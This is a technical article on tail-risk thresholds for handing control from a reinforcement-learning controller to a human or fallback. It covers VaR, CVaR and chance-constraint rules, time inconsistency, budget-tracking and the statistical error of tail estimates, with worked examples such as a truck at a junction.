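# Tail-risk thresholds for handing control from a reinforcement learner to a human or fallback

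## What a tail-risk handover rule is

A tail-risk handover rule transfers control from a learned controller to a person or a simpler controller when the estimated risk of a rare, severe outcome rises above a fixed bound. The learned controller is trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Handover rules suit robots, vehicles and other systems that usually work well but whose occasional failures do serious harm.

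Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, simulated a 12-metre truck that must cross a road and yield to the traffic on it, while objects beside the road hide the approaching cars. They trained the controller for three million steps in this kind of traffic, so its training covered such junctions. In one situation, the truck drives towards the crossing at 15 metres per second while a hidden car approaches from the west. The controller predicts a good result if the truck drives on, but with a probability of somewhat under 10% that the result will be bad, because a car may appear when the truck can no longer stop. More training would not remove that probability. A handover rule compares it, or some other summary of the bad outcomes, with a limit the designers have chosen.

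### The parts of the system

A policy is a mapping from states (the situation as the controller's inputs describe it) to actions. The task policy is the learned policy that pursues the task, here crossing the road. The return is the sum of all rewards that follow an action, usually with a discount: a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times its size, for some $\gamma$ just below 1. The cost return is the same kind of sum for harm. If $c_{t+k}$ is the cost $k$ steps after the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$, then

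$$C(s,a) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k c_{t+k}.$$

This is a random quantity, since the same action in the same state can turn out differently.

A critic is a network that estimates the consequences of an action before the controller takes it. An ordinary critic predicts only the average return. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution, often as a list of quantiles. If it predicts 100 quantiles of cost, the five highest describe the worst 5% of costs. A safety critic predicts the probability that the system will later break a constraint, such as never touching another vehicle, and often gives less weight to violations further in the future.

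Handover means passing control from the task policy to a fallback, for one step or longer. The fallback may be a stop action, a hand-built controller, a learned recovery policy or a person. For the truck at the junction, the fallback is the action "stop", provided the truck can still halt before the crossing. Otherwise the task policy keeps control, because stopping in the middle of the junction could cause more collisions. A person needs time to take over, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, also requires a safe waiting behaviour whenever this delay exceeds the remaining safety margin. The task policy, rule and fallback together make up the combined policy. Collisions should be counted for the combined policy because it drives the truck.

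### Why look at the tail and not only at ignorance

The result of an action can be uncertain because the world is random (aleatoric uncertainty), as with the hidden car, or because the controller lacks data (epistemic uncertainty), as when one trained in ordinary traffic meets a speeding driver. More data can remove only epistemic uncertainty. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that outcomes still vary from run to run when the environment is perfectly known.

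An obvious design hands over control when the controller has too little training experience of the situation. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) describes one for a truck on a simulated motorway. Ten networks, each trained on a different sample of the experience, estimate the value of every action. The controller may not take an action if the estimates for it vary too much relative to their mean, and the truck brakes hard if no action passes this test. This is a sensible guard against unfamiliar situations, such as oncoming traffic on a road that was one-way in training. It may not help at all at the familiar junction, because all ten networks have been trained on plenty of hidden cars by the end of training. Their estimates of the average value of crossing can therefore be too close together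 to trigger the rule, however bad the rare collision is.

The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to tell apart from data. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods for separating them, using regression problems with artificial targets so that the true values could be computed. The estimates' rank correlation with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric. One method's two estimates ranked the inputs identically, although the true quantities correlated at only 0.42 by the most favourable definition. The tests used prediction tasks rather than controllers, so the figures do not carry over directly. Still, a handover rule that triggers only on epistemic uncertainty depends on a separation that even the best of the 17 methods achieved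 only partially.

A tail measure needs no such separation, because it covers the worst few per cent of predicted outcomes whatever their origin. But a distributional critic may predict a narrow, harmless distribution without justification when it is far from its training data, and then a tail rule will not fire either. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) found that learned return distributions can misstate risk even in the games used for training. There is a case for using both triggers. The 2021 junction system has one threshold on the spread of predicted returns and another on disagreement between networks.

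### Three measures of a bad tail

All formulas here use costs, so larger numbers are worse and the bad outcomes lie in the upper tail. The tail level $\alpha$ is the share of worst outcomes under consideration, such as 0.05 or 0.01. Finance papers also work with losses, but they usually write $\alpha$ for the confidence level, such as 0.95 or 0.99. Hoel and colleagues work with returns, so their bad outcomes lie in the lower tail.

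Value at risk, or VaR, is the cost at which the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes begins:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{z : P(C \le z) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over that worst share:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du = \min_z \left\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E[\max(C-z,\,0)] \right\}.$$

The expression on the right is convenient for optimisation, and its minimum lies at $z = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)$.

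A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation and ignores its size:

$$P(\text{violation} \mid s,a) \le \varepsilon.$$

If a "violation" is a cost return above some level $c$, the chance constraint is equivalent to a bound on VaR, since $P(C > c) \le \varepsilon$ holds exactly when $\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le c$. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) states this equivalence and also that VaR is a lower bound for CVaR at the same level. So if the CVaR over the worst 1% is at most $c$, costs exceed $c$ with probability at most 1%. The converse fails because neither VaR nor the chance constraint limits how far costs can exceed $c$. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) calls this "a very serious shortcoming" of VaR.

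The two handover rules follow directly. The chance rule needs a safety critic:

```
a ← action that the task policy proposes in state s
p ← safety critic's probability of a violation after (s, a)
if p > ε:
    a ← action of the fallback in s
execute a
```

The CVaR rule needs a distributional critic with N quantiles of the cost return and a cost limit d:

```
a ← action that the task policy proposes in state s
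q ← distributional critic's N quantiles of cost after (s, a)
r ← mean of the highest α·N values in q
if r > d:
    a ← action of the fallback in s
execute a
```

The limits ε and d are the thresholds. Working systems use variations of these rules. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a rule similar to the chance rule that checks every available action and takes the most valuable one whose predicted risk is within the bound. If the task controller's first choice is too risky, it can therefore choose another action before the fallback acts. If no action is within the bound, the fallback takes the least risky one.

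*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) uses a rule close to the CVaR rule. A critic predicts how many steps a separately trained safety policy would need to bring the system back to a safe region, and the rule averages the worst 10% of the predicted distribution. The safety policy takes over when this average rises above one threshold and gives control back when it falls below a second, which is equal or lower. In one setting for balancing a pole on a cart, the thresholds were 70 and 30 steps, so a slight fall in the average did not immediately return control to the task policy.

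The two critics also predict returns under different policies. The junction critic assumes that the task policy keeps driving, so its estimate measures the danger of carrying on. The cart-pole critic assumes that the safety policy takes over after the next action, so its estimate measures whether a rescue would still work one step later. The same threshold would therefore mean different things in the two systems.

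### Two actions that the rules judge differently

Suppose action A causes no loss with probability 0.98, a loss of 10 with probability 0.015 and a loss of 100 with probability 0.005. Action B causes a loss of 10 with probability 0.04 and otherwise none. A violation is any loss of 10 or more.

| Measure | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Probability of a violation | 2% | 4% |
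| VaR, worst 1% | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 13 | 8 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 55 | 10 |

A chance rule with a limit of 3% stops B but not A, while a CVaR rule with a limit of 40 over the worst 1% stops A but not B. Both verdicts are valid, because B goes wrong more often and A goes wrong more severely. The designers have to decide which of these the threshold is meant to limit. If A's worst outcome cost 1,000 instead of 100, its violation probability and VaR would not change, but its worst-1% CVaR would rise to 505.

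The tail level matters as much as the limit. If the limit stayed at 40 but the average covered the worst 5% of outcomes, the CVaR rule would stop neither action, because A's rare disaster would be averaged with outcomes that cause no loss.

The worst 1% of A's outcomes consists of the 0.5% that cost 100 and another 0.5% out of the 1.5% that cost 10, so their average cost is (0.005 × 100 + 0.005 × 10) / 0.01 = 55. Rockafellar and Uryasev describe counting only part of the 1.5% as splitting an atom of probability. Averaging every cost at or above the VaR instead gives 32.5, which is too low and would let A pass a limit of 40. Averaging only the costs strictly above the VaR gives 100, which is too high.

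The examples so far used known probabilities, but a real rule has only the critic's estimates and can err in two ways. It can hand over control when the true risk is below the threshold (a false handover), or fail to hand over when the true risk is above it (a missed handover). Suppose the critic estimates A's worst outcome at 60 instead of 100 and gets everything else right. Its estimate of the worst-1% CVaR is then 35, so the rule does not fire and the handover is missed. The same error would not affect the chance rule, because 60 and 100 both count as violations. Whether a handover is false or missed depends on the true risk, not on what happens next, so a handover at the junction is not false merely because no car came.

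The deferral rate is the share of steps, or of episodes, in which the fallback takes control. The two measures can differ widely. For example, a rule that hands over control for one step in every 100-step episode has a deferral rate of 1% by steps and 100% by episodes.

### Why variance is a poor substitute

Many systems put the threshold on the variance of the predicted return, which can be computed from a distributional critic's output with no extra effort. The junction rule of Hoel and colleagues, for example, hands control to the fallback when the variance reaches $\sigma_a^2$. They tried values of $\sigma_a$ from 1 to 4. Sarykalin and colleagues distinguish risk measures, which evaluate outcomes relative to zero, from deviation measures such as the standard deviation, which evaluate only the width of a distribution. Variance also measures only width, so unusually good returns increase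 it as well as bad ones.

At the junction, the truck receives a reward of 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision, with a discount factor of 0.95 for each one-second step. In one invented case, the truck is certain to cross safely but takes either 5 or 40 seconds, with equal probability, depending on the traffic. The return is 7.7 or 1.3, with a variance of 10.4. In a second invented case, the truck has a 98% chance of crossing in 5 seconds and a 2% chance of colliding after 4 seconds. The return is 7.7 or −8.1, with a variance of 4.9. With $\sigma_a = 3$, a variance limit of 9, the rule hands over control in the first case, although the truck is certain to cross safely, but not in the second, where it could collide. If a collision were certain to happen at a known time, the variance would be zero.

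Replacing variance with CVaR does not fully solve this if the cost is the return with its sign reversed. Over the worst 1%, CVaR is −1.3 for the slow but safe crossing and 8.1 for the one that risks a collision. Over the worst 5%, the dangerous crossing looks marginally better, at −1.4 against −1.3, because quick and safe crossings make up three of those five percentage points. A separate cost signal that counts only collisions avoids this problem and gives the slow crossing a cost return of exactly zero.

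### Where the rules come from

The chance constraint comes from operations research, where Charnes and Cooper set out *Chance-Constrained Programming* in 1959 as a method for industrial planning under uncertainty. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), they explain that a plan may violate a constraint, up to a stated probability. The option to abstain from a decision came from pattern recognition. Chow's 1970 model, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* presents as the pioneering one, assigns a loss to abstaining, and the best classifier abstains whenever its expected loss from classifying a case is higher. The backup controller came from control engineering, where the simplest example is a machine's emergency stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) likewise allows a backup policy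 as simple as an external kill switch. Distributional critics came last, and Prasad traces the deep-learning versions to three algorithms from 2017 and 2018, C51, QR-DQN and IQN. They let a learning controller predict a whole distribution of returns for each action, from which a rule could compute a CVaR at every step.

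## What theory says a bound on one action guarantees over a whole task

A handover rule checks one action at a time, but the people who install it usually care about a whole journey or shift. A bound on each action may guarantee very little about the whole task, even if the critics make no errors. We assume error-free critics for now, so every gap described here comes from the rule and not from its estimates.

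### Small risks at every step

Suppose the chance of an immediate violation is 1% at each of 100 steps, whatever happened before. Every step satisfies a 1% bound, but the chance of completing all 100 without a violation is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the chance of at least one violation is 63%. To keep the risk over the whole task at 5%, the chance at each step can be only about 0.05%.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the requirement on the whole task as a joint chance constraint:

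$$P(s_h \text{ is unsafe for some } h \le H) \le \xi.$$

According to the survey, a limit on the probability of any failure during the task is hard to solve for directly, and one approach from control theory instead limits the sum of the failure probabilities at each step. The sum never underestimates the risk, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For 100 independent steps, the sum greatly overestimates the risk at 1% per step (100% instead of 63%), but in the range that matters, around 0.05% per step, it is nearly exact (5% instead of 4.9%).

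A limit on the average violation rate per step guarantees less than the same limit on the expected total over the task. A requirement that the system be safe 99% of the time, averaged over 100 steps, permits a policy that violates the constraint for exactly one step in every run. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) therefore treats such averages as necessary but not sufficient for safety. If the expected number of violating steps is at most 0.01 per task, the probability of any violation is at most 1%, because each run with a violation contributes at least one step. The converse does not hold. A system that fails in one run out of 100 and then stays in violation for 50 steps also has a violation probability of 1%, but its expected count is 0.5, so the limit would reject it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general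 point that a limit on cumulative cost can imply a limit on probability without being equivalent to it.

Extending the critic's horizon helps only if it reaches the end of the task. With a 1% risk per step, the risk over the next ten steps is always 9.6%, so a 10% bound on a ten-step window never triggers a handover, however long the task lasts. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) covers both this moving window and one that shrinks towards a fixed end. An earlier version of that work, *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021), shows that the controller still needs to check only an instant ahead, if it checks whether the long-run probability of staying safe is about to fall below the required level.

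### Discounting hides distant harm

Many safety critics do look beyond the next few steps, but they discount. The critic in *Recovery RL* (2020), a method that switches between a task policy and a learned recovery policy, estimates

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{k}\, c_{t+k}\right],$$

where $c$ is 1 at a violation, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. If a crash is certain to happen 50 steps ahead and the risk discount is 0.9, this comes to $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. A rule with a 1% bound lets the action pass.

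The rule first fires when the crash is 43 steps away, which is early enough for a robot arm that can halt in three steps but too late for a vehicle that passed its last exit 45 steps before the crash. The discount and the threshold therefore have to fit the time the fallback needs. With a 1% bound and a fallback that needs 50 steps, the discount must be above 0.912 for a crash that is certain to trigger the rule in time, and above 0.955 for a crash with a probability of 10%.

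*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* relates discounted sums to undiscounted ones over a random horizon. By that relation, the discounted probability of a violation from a critic with a discount of 0.9 is the true probability for a task that has a 10% chance of ending after each step, and so lasts ten steps on average. If the real task lasts a thousand steps, the critic's estimate is not the probability of a violation over that task.

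The effect appears even with mild discounting. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) computes the states from which a controller can keep a simulated pendulum near upright forever with probability one, despite random disturbances. It compares this set with approximations from an existing discounted method. The undiscounted version of that method comes closest. Discount factors of about 0.99 and 0.98 per step make the estimated safe region slightly too large, and 0.97 enlarges it more clearly. From each wrongly included state, every policy has some chance of failing to keep the pendulum near upright.

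### A plan that passes at the start and fails halfway

Another problem with CVaR rules is that they can accept a plan at the start and reject it partway through, even when the critic estimates losses to the end of the task without discounting. Suppose the agent reaches a state B with probability 0.1, and at B it loses 100 with probability 0.1. Otherwise it loses nothing. At the start, the probability of the loss is 1%, so the average over the worst 10% of outcomes is 0.01 × 100 / 0.1 = 10. At B, the probability is 10%, so the loss makes up all of the worst 10% of outcomes and the average is 100. A rule with a bound of 20 therefore accepts the plan at the start but hands over control if the agent reaches B.

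The estimate at the start already included the possibility of reaching B. Whether the handover helps depends on the fallback. If an emergency stop at B always causes a loss of 5, the combined policy loses 5 with probability 0.1, and its worst-10% CVaR from the start is 5, down from 10. If the stop always causes a loss of 30, the CVaR from the start rises from 10 to 30, even though the rule was meant to keep it below 20.

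Decision theorists call this time inconsistency. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives a similar example with two plans, measured in rewards, so higher values are better. At the start, the worst-10% CVaR is 0.7 for the first plan and 0 for the second, so the agent chooses the first. At the second decision, the CVaR of what remains is −2 for the first plan and still 0 for the second, so the agent abandons the first plan.

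There are three ways to apply CVaR to a sequence of decisions, and they disagree here.

- Static CVaR applies the measure once, to the total cost of the whole task as seen from the start.
- Iterated CVaR, also called nested or dynamic, applies it at every step to the CVaR of the next step: $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[c_0 + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[c_1 + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[c_2 + \dots]]]$.
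- Fixed CVaR, the name in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), takes the full distribution of future costs afresh in each state and always uses the same tail level. The CVaR handover rule does this.

| Measure, with a 10% tail | At the start | At B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed CVaR | 10 | 100 |
| Static CVaR, followed through to B | 10 | 10 |
| Iterated CVaR | 100 | 100 |

In the second row, all of B's outcomes belong to the worst 10% as seen from the start, because B has a probability of 10%. The tail level that matches the original plan is therefore 100% at B, and the average over all of B's outcomes is 10. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* describes the same adjustment in its example, where the tail level rises from 0.1 at the start to 1.0 at the second decision.

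Iterated CVaR would have rejected the plan at the start. It is consistent because it takes the worst 10% of the worst 10%, so a loss with a probability of 1% counts in full. The tail gets thinner with each further stage, and over a long task the measure can approach the worst case. In a second example from the same paper, an outcome of −5 has a probability of only 0.001 even from the second decision point, yet it still determines the iterated measure at the start, so the agent accepts a certain −4 to avoid it. Rigter also finds this measure harder to interpret. A limit of 20 on static CVaR describes the worst tenth of all runs, whereas the same limit on iterated CVaR has no comparably simple meaning.

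*Two steps to risk sensitivity* compares the three measures in a small grid world. Leaving on the right gives a reward of 3, leaving on the left a penalty of 2, and falling off the bottom a penalty of 15. Moves to the right are twice as likely to slip downwards as moves to the left. With a tail level of 0.18, the agent with static CVaR heads for the goal from every square, even along the edge of the drop. The agent with iterated CVaR gives up on its first move. The agent with fixed CVaR sets out for the goal but turns back after slipping down a row, as a handover rule with a fixed threshold does at B.

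This affects how an agent is trained as well as when it hands over control. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that agents using learned return distributions to act cautiously had policies that were optimal for neither static nor iterated CVaR.

### Carrying the budget in the state

If static CVaR is the quantity the designers care about, the controller has to remember something about the past. It does not need the whole history. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that one extra number is enough, namely the budget that remains. After a step with cost $c_t$, the remaining budget becomes

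$$b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ converts the budget into the next step's units, because a later cost counts for less when measured from the start.

This works because CVaR can be written as a minimum over $z$, and for a given $z$ only the expected overshoot $E[\max(C-z,0)]$ depends on the policy. The expected overshoot is the average amount by which the total cost exceeds $z$. Unlike a CVaR, an average can be computed step by step from its values at the successor states. In the example with state B, the best $z$ is zero, and no cost has been incurred before B. The expected overshoot from B is 10 if the task policy continues, 30 with the high-cost emergency stop and 5 with the low-cost one. Choosing the option with the lowest expected overshoot at B also gives the lowest CVaR at the start, which removes the inconsistency.

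Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extend the idea to critics that predict whole distributions. They call the extra number the stock and keep a return distribution for each combination of state and stock. For CVaR, they prove that their method, combined with a grid search over the starting stock, finds a policy as close to the best as desired. They leave the range of the search to be settled case by case.

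In the original formulation, the learner receives no signal until the end of the task, which is a practical weakness. Muni and colleagues address this by penalizing each step by the part of its cost that exceeds the remaining budget. With a budget of 5, no discounting and successive costs of 3, 4 and 2, the penalties are 0, 2 and 2, which sum to the overshoot of 4. They prove that repeated updates converge to the correct values from any bounded starting guess, whereas the older update converges to zero everywhere if its values are kept bounded. Both works train policies and do not test handover rules, but the expected overshoot is exactly what a consistent CVaR trigger would need.

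The same device serves chance constraints on a total cost. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, build a table with the probability of overspending for each state, remaining budget and time. They round the starting budget down and every charge up, so the table errs on the safe side. They then ask how much data a learner needs if it does not know how the world responds to its actions. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of samples grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

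$$SA\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of return (not a threshold), and $\rho$ is the margin by which the comparison policy stays within the permitted violation probability. They also prove that no method can do substantially better. The first term is what learning a good policy usually requires without any constraint, so the chance constraint adds only the second term, which quadruples when the margin is halved. The result assumes that each action has a limited number of possible next states and that a planner can solve the constrained problem after the data are collected, though this planning may be slow.

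The test case is a battery in a simulated 14-node power network, where the probability that total overload exceeds its budget must be at most 15%. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the method in all 60 trials found the best policy in the class considered. A comparison method instead limited the expected overload tightly enough to guarantee the same 15%. It returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. Even with perfect knowledge, its best return was 4.455, compared with 4.464 for the first method, a small loss in this case.

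ProSh (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, *PROSH*, 2025) comes closest to a handover rule with a memory. Its budget limits the expected discounted cost, not the CVaR. The task policy proposes a probability and a share of the budget for each action, and a shield checks these proposals. The shield first raises any share that is below the lowest expected cost attainable after that action. If the probability-weighted sum of the shares then exceeds the current budget, the shield mixes in the safest action with just enough probability to bring the sum back within the budget. ProSh can therefore hand over control only some of the time, for example in 30% of cases.

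The budget also changes with the state the agent reaches. In the example with state B, suppose there is no discounting and no policy can achieve an expected cost below 10 from B. The lowest expected cost after the first action is then 1. If the task policy assigned that action a budget of 2, the extra 1 is added to the lowest expected cost from whichever state comes next. The budget becomes 11 at B and 1 elsewhere, which averages 2. Continuing from B has an expected cost of 10, which is within the budget of 11, so the shield does not intervene.

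With a perfect critic, the expected cost of a ProSh policy never exceeds the starting budget. This guarantee covers only the average, so individual runs may cost far more. Allowing such runs can increase reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with several methods on six simulated robot tasks, including PPO-Saute, which tries to keep each run within its budget. On two navigation tasks, PPO-Saute was always safe but earned hardly any reward. ProSh earned more on these tasks, and its costs were below the limit on average, but not reliably. On a third task, with a hopping robot, PPO-Saute was safe and also earned the most reward.

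### Whose future the critic predicts

A predicted risk depends on who is assumed to be in control after the next action, as with the junction and cart-pole critics. *Recovery RL* defines its critic for "the current policy", and *MESA* (2021) reuses that critic in a chance rule. A handover rule adds a third candidate besides the task policy and the fallback, which is the combined policy with all its later handovers.

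Two invented cases, both with a 5% bound and no discounting, show how much depends on the choice. In the first, the task policy is certain to hit a wall in 50 steps, but the fallback can stop the vehicle with a 0.1% failure rate if at least five steps remain. In the second, the task lasts 100 steps, each step under the task policy carries an immediate risk of 1%, and the fallback can take over for single steps without risk.

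| After the next action, the critic assumes | Wall 50 steps ahead | 1% risk at each of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | Hands over at once | Fallback acts until five steps remain; total risk 4.9% |
| Fallback | Hands over five steps before the wall | Never hands over; total risk 63% |
| Combined policy | Hands over five steps before the wall | Fallback acts until five steps remain; total risk 4.9% |

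In the first case, the critic that assumes the task policy will stay in control loses 45 steps of useful driving because it does not account for the later rescue by the fallback. In the second case, the critic that assumes the fallback will take over after the next step does not account for how risk accumulates. It repeatedly predicts one more risky step followed by safety, so the task policy keeps getting another step.

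Only the third critic avoids both mistakes, and it also gives a bound for the whole task. If the rule permits the first action, the predicted probability of a violation under the combined policy, which is the one that actually runs, is at most 5%. But the definition is circular, because the critic and the rule depend on each other. In a task with a fixed end, the designers can work backwards from the last step. In an open-ended task, they have to learn both together, and a critic trained under one threshold is no longer correct under another.

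### When the fallback is no safer

The bound for the combined policy does not cover cases where the rule hands over control, because the risk is then the fallback's. An absolute threshold does not account for that risk. If the truck is already in the middle of the junction, driving on might carry a 10% risk of collision and stopping a 12% risk, but a rule with a 1% bound would still stop it.

The fallback's own risk matters most when the uncertainty is aleatoric. A fallback that does not rely on the learner's data, such as an experienced driver, might well escape a danger caused by missing data, but a car hidden behind a building is hidden from the driver too. Irreducible risk therefore justifies a handover on safety grounds only if the fallback has a lower tail risk, perhaps because it drives more slowly, brakes harder or has a better view. A high risk estimate for the task policy cannot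 show that the fallback is safer.

The argument leads to a comparative rule, which needs two estimates and a tolerance η:

```
a ← action that the task policy proposes in state s
r1 ← risk if a comes next and the fallback acts from then on
r2 ← risk if the fallback acts from now on
if r1 − r2 > η:
    a ← action of the fallback in s
execute a
```

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* uses this rule for violation probabilities. To see what it guarantees, start with the fallback in control for the whole task. Now let the task policy take the first action. If the rule permits it, the risk rises by at most η. Let it take the second action as well, and the risk again rises by at most η. After $T$ steps, the combined policy's risk is at most that of the fallback plus $T\eta$. With discounting, the theorem in the paper gives

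$$\text{risk of combined policy} \le \text{risk of fallback from the start} + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the tolerance per step, η, is 0, the combined policy is at least as safe as the fallback. With a discount factor of 0.99, an η of 0.05% allows up to 5 percentage points more risk than the fallback over the whole task, while an η of 1% allows up to 100 and so guarantees nothing. The comparative rule therefore solves the accumulation problem only if η is tiny.

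The fallback has to be safe from the starting state but not everywhere. In states where the fallback would not reduce the risk, the risk estimates for the action and the fallback are about equal, so the rule does not override the task policy. The paper criticises absolute thresholds, including the one in *Recovery RL*, for being too conservative in such states. The comparative rule can also be stricter than an absolute threshold. If an action has a risk of 0.9% and the fallback has almost none, a 1% bound permits the action, but the comparative rule with a small η rejects it.

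The comparison needs more care for CVaR, because the step-by-step argument relies on averages. At state B, the worst-10% CVaR is 100 under the task policy and 30 with the expensive emergency stop. Comparing these values favours the handover, even though it raises the CVaR measured from the start from 10 to 30. Comparing the expected overshoots, 10 under the task policy and 30 with the stop, gives the right answer because they are averages. A comparative CVaR rule should therefore compare expected overshoots of the remaining budget, not the CVaRs that a distributional critic gives in the current state.

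Safety also has to be weighed against the drawbacks of a handover. If the fallback is a risk-free stop action, a rule with η = 0 blocks every action that carries any risk, so the truck never crosses a junction.

### What safety costs in completed tasks

If the model is small enough, we can compute exactly how much a given level of safety reduces the chance of completing the task. Omidi and colleagues did this for a simulated ship on a river with random wind. The ship should reach a port without touching the banks or an island. It can also anchor permanently in a patch of shallow water, where it is safe, but it has to get there first. For each required probability of staying safe, they computed the policy with the highest chance of reaching the port.

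| Required safety | Reaches port | Anchors for good | Hits bank or island |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8% | 87% | 5% |
| 0.85 | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| 0.65 | 67% | 0% | 33% |

The last requirement has no effect, because the policy with the best chance of arriving is already safe with a probability of 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.85, each additional percentage point of safety lowers the chance of arriving by about 1.5 points. Between 0.85 and 0.95 it lowers it by 3.2 points on average, and between 0.925 and 0.95 by 4.2. These figures are optimal for this ship, river and fallback, so better training or a cleverer trigger could not improve on them. They depend on the model, which is a grid of positions with wind effects estimated from 100 random samples for each position and steering angle. A fallback that could also bring the ship to port would change them completely.

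Reaching the optimum can require memory, as Omidi and colleagues prove with a single repeated gamble. In one version, the agent can wait or try, and its attempts eventually end in success with probability 0.8 or disaster with probability 0.2. The permitted risk is 0.16. A policy that looks only at the current state and tries with any probability above zero will keep trying until the gamble is decided, so its risk is 0.2. The only such policy within the limit is to wait forever. An agent that chooses at random once, at the start, and remembers its choice can commit to trying with probability 0.8, which gives it a risk of exactly 0.16 and a 0.64 chance of success.

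A handover rule with a fixed threshold on the current state has the same limitation if the task policy and the fallback also have no memory. For the ship, the loss was modest. Omidi and colleagues compared the optimal policy, which uses memory, with a memoryless policy built from the same solution, at 12 safety levels. The largest relative difference was at a required safety of 0.932, where the ship reached the port in 16.0% of cases with memory and 13.8% without.

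## What statistics says about errors in tail estimates

A critic learns tail risk from outcomes, and few of them fall in the tail. With 10,000 independent outcomes, a CVaR over the worst 1% averages only the 100 highest costs. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) studies how to learn tail risk without exposing individual records, but part of its analysis applies to any learner. If costs lie between 0 and a known maximum, the error of the best possible estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, where $n$ is the number of outcomes and $\alpha$ is the fraction in the tail. The error therefore depends on the number of tail outcomes, $\alpha n$, which is 100 in this example.

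### The estimator and how far off it can be

The usual estimate of CVaR takes the minimisation formula and replaces the expectation with an average over the observed costs $C_1, \dots, C_n$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \min_z \left\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(C_i - z,\,0) \right\}.$$

When $\alpha n$ is a whole number, this is the average of the $\alpha n$ highest costs.

In the earlier example, action A has a loss of 100 with probability 0.005 and otherwise a loss of 10 or 0. Its worst-1% CVaR is 55, so a rule with a limit of 40 should hand over control. Whether it does depends on how much data is used to estimate the CVaR.

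| Outcomes observed | Outcomes in the worst 1% | Chance of a missed handover |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 100 | under 1% |

With 100 outcomes, the estimate is the highest cost so far. It equals 100 if the disaster has happened and at most 10 if it has not. On average it is 44, below the true value of 55, because the formula uses the $z$ that gives the lowest value on this sample.

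A single outcome can change the estimate a lot. Mansouri proves that changing one outcome shifts the estimate by at most the maximum cost divided by $\alpha n$, and never by more than the maximum cost itself. If costs can reach 100, changing one of 10,000 outcomes can shift a worst-1% estimate by 1 point, and changing one of 200 can shift it by 50.

Concentration bounds state how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, quote a pair that Brown proved in 2007 for costs in an interval of width $w$. Each holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

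$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha \le w\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \le \frac{w}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The left-hand bound limits underestimates, which cause missed handovers, and the right-hand bound limits overestimates, which cause false handovers. For costs between 0 and 100, a 1% tail, 10,000 outcomes and 95% confidence, the bounds are 45 and 122 respectively. The second is useless here because no error can exceed 100.

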